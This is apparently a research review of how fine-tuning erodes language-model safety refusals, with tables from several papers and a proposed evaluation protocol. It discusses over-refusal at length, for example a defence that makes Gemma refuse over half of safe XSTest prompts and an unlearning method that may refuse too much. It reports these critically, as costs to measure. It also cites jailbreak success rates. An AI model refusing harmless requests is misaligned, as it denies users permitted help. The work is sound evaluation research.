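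The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on Dolly. A-GEM is the method that removes conflicts with stored safety examples from each training step. TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, and the harmless prompts come from the jailbreak benchmark WildJailbreak. All figures except the MT-Bench scores are percentages.

| Training | MT-Bench | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, jailbreaks | Score on harmless prompts | TruthfulQA |
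|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.46 | 16.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 | 32.6 |
| Better settings | 4.89 | 4.6 | 48.9 | 74.8 | 37.2 |
| LoRA | Not reported | 3.7 | 44.4 | 73.3 | 42.8 |
| A-GEM | 3.81 | 0.6 | 43.9 | 67.6 | 34.4 |
| Weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.7 | 37.3 | 80.0 | 49.4 |

Better settings cut attack success on plain requests from 16.0% to 4.6%, and averaging the weights during training cut it to 2.7%. These figures come from keyword matching, which labels an answer safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase, so it can miss harmful instructions that follow a warning. But GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, also fell from 1.59 to 1.34 with better settings and to 1.02 with averaging.

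The better settings lowered the score on harmless prompts by almost six points. The drop was nine points for a Qwen model and five for a Phi model. Each result seems to come from only 210 prompts, but the score fell for all three models. Weight averaging avoided most of this loss on Llama and Qwen.

The claim that utility was maintained rests mainly on MT-Bench scores, which are not very reliable. The paper reports a score of 4.46 for ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly in one place and 3.88 in another, with the same attack success rate. That difference is larger than the gain from better settings. The main results also omit the original model's score. *Safe LoRA* reported 6.31 for the same model, though with a different judge, so fine-tuning may not have taught these models anything that improves MT-Bench scores.

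It is also unclear why averaging works. The printed rule is

average ← η × previous average + (1 − η) × current weights

With η = 0.25, the value that gave the best results, the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps. The average is then almost identical to the current weights, so averaging of this kind can't explain such a large gain in safety. Perhaps the code mixes in the original model's weights at every step. In that case, if every step had the same size and direction, the model could never get further from its starting point than three steps would take it. Averaging would then strictly limit how far the model can move, and MT-Bench would be a poor test of what that limit prevents it from learning.

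Other evidence strengthens the argument that the trade-off can be avoided. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data, starting with smaller steps prevented most of the damage to safety with no measurable loss of capability. The choice of data also matters. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,000 Orca examples, the attack success rate was zero even without a safety method.

Training settings can also distort comparisons between safety methods. *AsFT* (2025) reports that SafeInstr and BEA, which add safety examples to the training data, work well only within a narrow range of learning rates. Fraser and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had hardly explored how the learning rate and the optimizer affect safety. One method may therefore look better or worse than another only because of the learning rate used. But tuning doesn't always eliminate the capability loss. It reduced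 the knowledge lost to hardening in most of the TamperBench tests, but a substantial loss remained.

### Do crude constraints cause the cost?

A penalty on all weight changes can reduce capability without improving safety. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty lowered the MT-Bench score after Alpaca training from 4.98 to 4.13 and left attack success unchanged at 18.46%. A more selective constraint might do better if developers knew which changes to block.

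In *Fora*, Zhou and Xie (2026) argue that many projection methods protect the wrong directions. Some protect the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most, but those reflect everything the model has learned. For example, if a layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 1, and translation uses only the second, protecting the larger weight leaves translation unprotected.

Fora instead looks at the inputs a layer receives when the model uses the ability in question. It runs the model on sample prompts, stacks each layer's inputs into a matrix X with N rows, and computes

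C = XᵀX ÷ N

The 16 leading eigenvectors of C, which form the columns of Q, are the directions in which these inputs are strongest. The weight update is

ΔW = P_U M P_Q + a small correction, where P_Q = I − QQᵀ

M is the matrix that training can change freely. For any input x that lies within the 16 directions, P_Q x is zero, so M has no effect on it. P_U keeps M from changing the layer's strongest output directions. The correction term allows small adjustments to the protected ability.

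Zhou and Xie fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 5,000 examples of translation or maths, then trained it on 1,000 examples of a different task. The table compares two of these experiments. In one, the model learned to parse sentences into logical forms while trying to preserve its translation ability. In the other, it learned translation while trying to preserve its maths ability. The weight-based version differs from Fora mainly because it uses the original weights to choose the input directions. LwF here matches the earlier model's output probabilities on the new task, much like a KL penalty. Lower perplexity is better, and chrF measures overlap with a reference translation.

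| Method | Parsing learned (%) | Translation kept (perplexity) | Translation learned (chrF) | Maths kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | Not reported | 4.35 | Not reported | 49.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.0 | 4.74 | 0.396 | 47.4 |
| Weight-based projection | 98.9 | 4.86 | 0.395 | 47.1 |
| LwF | 92.1 | 4.39 | 0.395 | 48.3 |
| Fora | 98.7 | 4.39 | 0.390 | 48.8 |

These results are averages over five seeds. Weight-based projection protected the old abilities no better than ordinary fine-tuning, although it covered 100 input directions per layer, compared with Fora's 16. LwF preserved translation as well as Fora did but lost seven points on parsing. Fora's drawback was a slightly lower chrF score when the model learned translation. Zhou and Xie suggest that translation and maths share some of the directions Fora blocks.

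The evidence comes from only one small model, and even ordinary fine-tuning did little damage to it. Because scores are missing, we also can't calculate the share of the gain retained. Most importantly, Zhou and Xie preserved translation and maths, not refusals. GuardSpace already builds a similar projector from harmful prompts. Safe LoRA builds its projector from the difference between two models' weights, an approach the Fora experiments don't test.

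Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect general ability during safety training. Their method, OGPSA, computes gradients on a few hundred general examples and removes those directions from each safety gradient g:

g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general gradients. If g is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), then g′ is (0, 4). A small step along g′ leaves the general loss almost unchanged, but it reduces the safety loss only 16/25 as fast. The more the two gradients overlap, the more the projection slows safety learning, even when the shared part it removes would have helped both goals.

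The researchers trained two models on 10,000 harmful requests, first using refusals as example answers and then using pairs of a refusal and an unsafe answer. In the table, StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and AdvGLUE tests language tasks with misleading changes to the text. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model and training | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA | AdvGLUE |
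|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 0.3 | 34.5 |
| With OGPSA | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 3.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 | 77.6 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 | 66.9 |
| With OGPSA | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 | 72.4 |

OGPSA recovered nearly all of Qwen's lost instruction-following ability and more than half of Llama's. However, Llama's gain came with some loss of safety, and Qwen's MMLU score fell further than with ordinary training.

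The paper's summary figure exaggerates the benefit of OGPSA. It is the average percentage change from the original model over ten benchmarks, and for Llama it is 19.7% with ordinary training and 33.0% with OGPSA. The SimpleQA score is 0.3% with ordinary training and 3.3% with OGPSA, a large difference relative to the original model's 1.9%. Without that benchmark, Llama's average would be 31.4% with ordinary training and 28.6% with OGPSA. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

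The SimpleQA losses may partly reflect over-refusal, since a model trained only on refusals may decline factual questions it could have answered. In another experiment, protecting gradients computed on 200 maths problems raised Qwen's SimpleQA score from 0.8% to 3.4%. Maths problems seem unlikely to preserve obscure facts, but they could preserve the model's tendency to answer. The paper doesn't settle this, because it uses only the unsafe prompts from XSTest.

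Constraints can be selective without using projection. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that developers should limit how often safety gets worse, because an acceptable average can hide severe failures on a few prompts. They report that this approach gives better task performance and fewer safety regressions than controlling average safety loss.

### Why a fixed projection may stop working

OGPSA recomputes its protected directions every few steps. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, at the start of preference training, Qwen scored 1.5% on SimpleQA, no better than the 1.6% it scored without any projection. Recomputing them every five steps gave 3.4%, although computing them once gave a higher MMLU score (74.9% against 72.8%).

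Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory that may explain why protected directions go out of date. Its main subject is why harmless tasks damage safety. Near the aligned model, they approximate the damage from a weight change d as

damage ≈ ½ dᵀFd

F is the Fisher information matrix, which is large in directions where a small change greatly alters the model's safe answers. The theory assumes that only a few directions are this sensitive, that the task gradient initially avoids them, and that the curvature of the task loss bends training towards them.

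An invented example shows how this can happen. Let a be movement along a direction that helps the task and s movement along a sensitive one, with

task loss = −a + c × a × s

At the start, *a* and *s* are both zero, and the gradient has no component along *s*. Once *a* has grown, the gradient along *s* is *c* × *a*, so training starts to change *s* too. After a short time *t*, *a* is about *t* and *s* is about −*ct*² ÷ 2. The damage depends on *s*², so it grows with *t*⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. This would look like a sudden collapse after a safe beginning.

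A developer who checks only the first gradient would therefore miss the danger. Springer and colleagues conclude that fixed projections give only temporary protection, but their main theorem doesn't prove this because it describes training without projection. In the example, removing s from every update would keep s at zero forever. A fixed projection fails only if new directions become sensitive as the weights change. Springer and colleagues argue that this happens, but they treat it as a minor correction in their proofs and don't include a projection method in their main experiments.

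The experiments support parts of the theory. In both models tested, sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. A score for how far the weights had moved along those directions mostly distinguished dangerous datasets from safe ones after full fine-tuning, but not after LoRA. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the curvature that the theory depends on, because doing so would have taken too much computation.

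They also state that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but their table has exceptions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness score of Llama-3.2-3B was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or maths problems. Full fine-tuning raised it to 1.77 with the dialogue summaries and 1.38 with the maths problems.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning preserves the shape of the loss landscape for harmful content. If so, a projector computed once may stay useful for longer than Springer and colleagues expect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, however, attributes the damage to a growing drift towards "danger directions", while the "safety directions" stay unchanged. A projector that protects only the directions used for refusal might then miss the drift entirely.

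### Which claims can be true together?

The theory of Chen and colleagues is compatible with the evidence on training settings. Their bounds describe the best model that a given objective allows, and bad settings can produce a model that is both less safe and less capable than that. Better settings could then improve both safety and capability until the model reaches the objective's limit.

Springer and colleagues' theory is harder to reconcile with the finding about learning rates. In their equations, training time is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so halving the learning rate and doubling the steps should leave the damage unchanged. But Kim and colleagues found less damage with a lower learning rate, even when they trained for longer. Either the extra training didn't fully make up for the lower rate, or large, noisy updates do damage that the equations leave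 out.

Orca training and some of the LoRA runs on Llama did no measurable damage to safety, so the claim in Chen and colleagues' abstract that fine-tuning inevitably damages it is too strong. Good settings do not fully solve the problem, though, since the better-tuned Llama model still complied with almost half of the jailbreaks.

The swapped arithmetic experiment is the best evidence that crude constraints cause avoidable losses. The task doesn't conflict with refusing harmful requests, yet the KL penalty kept the model from learning it. Replay with selected examples let the model learn the task and prevented misalignment at least as well.

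The trade-off is unavoidable when the task and the safety data require different answers to the same request. A security company might want a model to write working attack code for its testers, while the safety data trains the model to refuse those requests. If the prompt doesn't show who is asking, the model can't satisfy both. Better settings and more precise projections can't remove this conflict. But GSM8K and film reviews contain no such conflict, so it can't explain the losses measured on them.

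## Which tests would show the full cost?

A research group could measure most of these losses with existing datasets. The evaluation below has seven parts, each of which detects a failure that a task score and an attack success rate can miss.

| Part | What to run | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned ordinary baseline | LoRA without a safety method, with its own search over learning rate, rank and number of passes | A method that looks good only because its rival had poor settings |
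| Share of gain retained | Task accuracy before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and with the method | A loss of a few points that is most of what the model learned |
| A task far from the model's habits | Arithmetic with swapped signs, or a query language that gives familiar keywords new meanings | A constraint that blocks any answer the aligned model finds improbable |
| Safe prompts that look unsafe | XSTest's 250 safe prompts and OR-Bench's hard subset | A low attack success rate that comes from refusing too much |
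| Calibration | ECE, average confidence and accuracy, on the task and on unrelated questions | Growing confidence in wrong answers |
| General benchmarks | MMLU-Pro and IFEval, with separate counts of wrong and unreadable answers | Lost knowledge, or knowledge that the model no longer states in the required form |
| Coherence | Perplexity of the model's own answers, and a person reading a sample of them | Nonsense that a judge labels as harmful, or as safe |

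Researchers should try as many settings for the ordinary LoRA baseline as for the safety method, and they should use separate questions to choose a checkpoint and to report its score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the most accurate of 20 checkpoints using the same scores they reported. On ARC, they had only 389 test questions. If all 20 checkpoints had been equally good, with independent errors, the chosen one would have scored about three points above its true accuracy. The real bias is probably smaller, because the checkpoints answered the same questions.

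Perplexity is easy to misuse as a test of coherence. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for comparing safety methods, uses it to measure how well each model predicts Wikipedia text. A model could do this well and still answer every question with a single letter, so the test should use the model's own answers. Even then it can miss repetition, because repeated text is highly predictable and gets a low perplexity. One of the paper's fine-tuned medical models, for example, answered a question about stealing controlled drugs by repeating a stock sentence about regulations. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the answers as well.

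### Comparing methods at equal safety

Nearly every method has a setting for its strength, such as Safe LoRA's threshold, the λ of a KL penalty or the share of weights that Antidote deletes. If a paper tests one value for each method, the methods differ in both safety and cost, and a cheap method may simply be a weak one. Here is an invented case, in which each cell gives the harmfulness rate and the task accuracy lost:

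| Setting | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10%, 1 point | 10%, 4 points |
| Medium | 6%, 3 points | 6%, 8 points |
| Strong | 2%, 9 points | 2%, 15 points |

Suppose method A loses less capability than method B at every level of safety, but A's developers recommend its strong setting and B's recommend its weak one. At these defaults A loses nine points and B loses four, so B appears to preserve more capability.

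Researchers can compare methods fairly by running each one over its whole range, from no effect to the strongest usable setting, and plotting the harmfulness rate against one side effect at a time. This gives a curve for each method, and researchers should compare the curves at the same harmfulness rate. If two curves cross, the better method depends on how much safety the user needs. Each side effect should have its own plot, since a good maths score could hide severe over-refusal in a combined total.

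A medical example from *SafeTune* shows how misleading a test at one setting can be. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations and then applied Task Arithmetic, which adds a safety vector to the weights. At full strength, the model refused only 13.5% of harmful HarmBench prompts and scored 20.7% on four-option medical exam questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. At a fifth of that strength, it refused 72.0% of the prompts and scored 50.0% on the exam questions.

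SafeMERGE, at its own tuned setting, happened to refuse 72.0% of the same prompts and scored 53.1% on the exam. The two methods were equally safe by that benchmark, and SafeMERGE scored three points higher. The comparison doesn't show how much learning either method preserved, because ordinary fine-tuning had lowered the exam score from 52.5% to 50.6%.

Hossain and colleagues apply the reverse of this rule to attacks in TamperBench. They report the most harmful result an attack can achieve while the model keeps at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score. A test of a safety method would fix the harmfulness rate and look for the smallest loss of capability.

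To show the full cost, a test needs to measure several costs at more than one setting of each method. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured task accuracy, over-refusal and running cost for 11 defences that work while a model is in use. With Gemma-2-9B, the Self-Defend defence reduced the share of unsafe prompts the model answered from 11% to zero, but it could make the model fully refuse more than half of XSTest's safe prompts. A milder version might have kept most of the safety with far fewer false refusals, but results from a single setting can't show whether it would.

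### Would weaker training do as well?

Any technique that makes fine-tuning change the model less is likely to preserve some refusals. Developers can limit that change without a safety method, so the plots should include three simple controls.

Stopping earlier takes the least compute to test, because a single ordinary run, saved at regular intervals, gives a curve of safety against accuracy. Testing a smaller learning rate takes a few more runs. At least one should include warmup, which by itself prevented most of the loss of safety from fine-tuning on harmless data in experiments by Qi and colleagues.

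The third control shrinks the finished update:

W = W₀ + c × BA

With c = 1 this is the ordinary fine-tuned model, and with c = 0 it is the aligned model. To test a repair such as Safe LoRA, one chooses c separately for each matrix so that the shrunken update is as large as the repaired one:

c = ‖repaired update‖_F ÷ ‖original update‖_F

If the original update has a norm of 10 and the repair reduces it to 4, the control multiplies the original by 0.4, so the two updates are the same size and differ only in direction. The repair's choice of directions was useful if the repaired model is safer than the control at the same accuracy, and added nothing if the two models are equally safe and accurate. For a KL penalty or another method that acts during training, the same test uses the distance between the final weights and the aligned model's weights as the norm.

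This control needs no data or training, and it would resolve the main doubt about Safe LoRA, which is that its fast formula may delete most of any update it changes. The *SafeTune* library already includes WiSE-FT, a method that averages fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which is the same as using one value of c for every matrix. The *SafeTune* paper gives no separate results for WiSE-FT. It does compare methods that act during training with ordinary runs of the same number of steps, so none of them can look safer just by training less.

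### How many questions are enough?

With 560 questions and an accuracy of 45%, the standard error √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) is 2.1 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 3.0 points. A difference must exceed 1.96 times that, or 5.8 points, to be significant at the 95% level.

Many tests are smaller. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, scores at most 300 items from each benchmark. The table repeats the calculation for other test sizes, always at 45% accuracy, and gives the results in percentage points.

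| Questions | Benchmark of this size | Standard error | Smallest significant difference | True difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | XSTest, unsafe prompts | 3.5 | 9.8 | 13.9 |
| 250 | XSTest, safe prompts | 3.1 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| 300 | Any benchmark capped at 300 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| 560 | MMLU-Pro in TamperBench | 2.1 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 1,319 | GSM8K | 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 12,032 | MMLU-Pro in full | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

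The last column is for planning tests. If the true difference equals the smallest significant one, the measured difference will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time.

Rates near zero have smaller standard errors. If a model refuses about 5% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the standard error is 1.4 points, and a difference of about four points is unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 5% to 25% is far beyond chance, even on this small benchmark.

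In a very small test, a change of a few answers can look dramatic as a percentage. In a second case study, on loan decisions, Seth and colleagues report that refusals of prompts designed to elicit unfair lending fell from 8.3% to zero after fine-tuning. The percentages for these prompts are all consistent with a set of 24, so refusals would have fallen from two to none. The share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. That would be an increase from 16 answers to 23, which is firmer evidence of damage.

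### Using the same questions for both models

The calculation above treats the two scores as independent. If both models answer the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question and leave out the questions on which they agree.

Suppose an ordinary model and one trained with the safety method answer the same 560 questions. Only the ordinary model is right on 54 of them, and only the safety-trained model is right on 30, a difference of 24 questions, or 4.3 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.0 points, and the difference would not be significant. But because both models answered the same questions, the difference depends only on the 84 where one was right and the other wrong, and these should split roughly equally if the models are equally accurate. The standard error is then about 1.6 points, so the 95% interval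 runs from 1.1 to 7.5 points and excludes zero.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison whenever two models take the same test. Miller calculates that, under fairly favourable assumptions, a test needs about 970 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. Asking each question several times also helps if the model's answers vary. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing helps most when the randomness in the answers is larger than the variation between questions.

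However, ten answers to the same question do not count as ten independent results, and neither do answers to ten questions about the same passage. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one, which assumes that the questions are independent.

Adding test questions can't remove the variation between training runs. If a method's true accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of two points, this variation alone gives the difference between two methods a standard error of 2.8 points with one run of each, or 1.3 points with five. The effect of a repair made after fine-tuning is easier to measure, because researchers can test the same fine-tuned model before and after the repair, which cancels most of the variation between runs.

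A loss that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In the example with 84 disagreements, the interval extends about 3.2 points either side of the measured difference, so even identical scores would be consistent with a three-point loss. Researchers who want to claim that a method doesn't reduce capability should decide in advance how large a loss would be negligible, then show that the whole interval for the loss lies below that limit. With the same rate of disagreement and a limit of two points, this takes about 2,900 questions.

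*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance. It also uses a null test, which compares a model with itself. The equivalent here would be to fine-tune the same model twice without any safety method, changing only the seed, and run the full evaluation on both versions. Any apparent capability cost between them would be due to noise.

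Testing for seven costs also creates seven chances of a false alarm. At the 95% level, a harmless method would fail at least one of seven independent tests about 30% of the time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that corrects for this and runs the paired tests. In a demonstration comparing nine well-known models on 14,042 MMLU questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction.

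### What the shared toolkits provide

Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) found in *SafeTuneBed* that more than 60% of 24 recent defences had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used. Researchers can build on their toolkit, which provides seven fine-tuning datasets through a common interface, each in a clean version and in versions with harmful examples mixed in. Developers can add their own methods and tests.

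SafeTuneBed would not reveal most of the costs in the first table. Its general tests are MMLU and MT-Bench, and it has no test of over-refusal or calibration. It takes its training settings from earlier papers instead of tuning them, and the demonstration uses only Llama-2-7B-Chat. The discussion of the results covers MMLU and MT-Bench but not how well the models learned their tasks. Attack success is measured by checking responses for refusal phrases. The list includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so a harmful answer that opens with "Hello!" counts as a refusal.

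TamperBench, its 2026 successor, has better general tests and searches for good settings, but it only includes defences that harden a model before fine-tuning. The *SafeTune* library is closer to what a full evaluation needs. It covers repairs, training methods, unlearning and steering, and its paper tests 16 combinations of model and task. The paper measures maths as well as safety, which showed that one repair, SCRUB, reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero.

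*SafeTune* also scores OR-Bench's hard prompts separately from its safety tests, which is the right design, but the paper's comparisons leave out those scores. They would have been especially useful for the strongest results. An unlearning method called NPO made Llama-3.2-3B refuse 99.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 78.1% for the original model. Such a large increase could well come with over-refusal. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a higher refusal rate as proof of safety. They ran everything with one seed and one training recipe, and report no calibration test.

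A group could start from *SafeTune* and add a calibration measure and a task with unfamiliar rules. It could then pass the answers to evalci, which reads the output of the scoring software that *SafeTune* uses for its capability tests. A company would need a commercial licence for *SafeTune*.

### What to run first

The computing time these tests need depends mostly on how many models researchers have to train. A repair can reuse one fine-tuned model at every setting, but a KL penalty needs a new run for each. With five settings, five seeds and three tasks, testing the penalty takes 75 runs. Researchers could instead try all the settings with one seed, which takes 15 runs, and then repeat only the setting that reaches the target safety with four more seeds, which takes another 12. This reduces the total to 27. For comparison, the SafeTuneBed demonstration used about 200 hours on one high-end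 processor.

A customer with a single-task model should first measure the share of gain retained on that task and compare it with the results from a tuned ordinary model and a shrunken update. If the shrunken update is as safe and as accurate as the safety method, the customer doesn't need the method. The second test is for over-refusal, preferably with a few hundred harmless questions from the customer's own field, such as a pharmacy's questions about overdoses and dangerous drug combinations. Calibration comes third, because it can be tested on the same task questions and matters whenever staff decide which answers to check. If the model writes free text and nobody sees a confidence score, reading a sample for coherence is a better third test.

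A provider choosing a default fine-tuning method for all its customers can't know what they will teach the model. It should first test the method on the task that requires answers far from the model's usual output, since a method that blocks unfamiliar answers will fail some customers completely. It should then test safe prompts that look unsafe, followed by general benchmarks with format errors counted separately, because losses on these would affect every customer.

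The provider should run these tests, and its safety tests, after fine-tuning on clean data as well as on contaminated data. In the SafeTuneBed demonstration, Lisa was the safest method when 30% of the Alpaca data was harmful, with an attack success rate of 18.6% compared with 38.5% for ordinary LoRA. With clean data, Lisa's rate reached 39% on some tasks, while ordinary LoRA's stayed at or below 25%. A provider whose customers mostly upload harmless data could therefore make those customers' models less safe by turning Lisa on for everyone.
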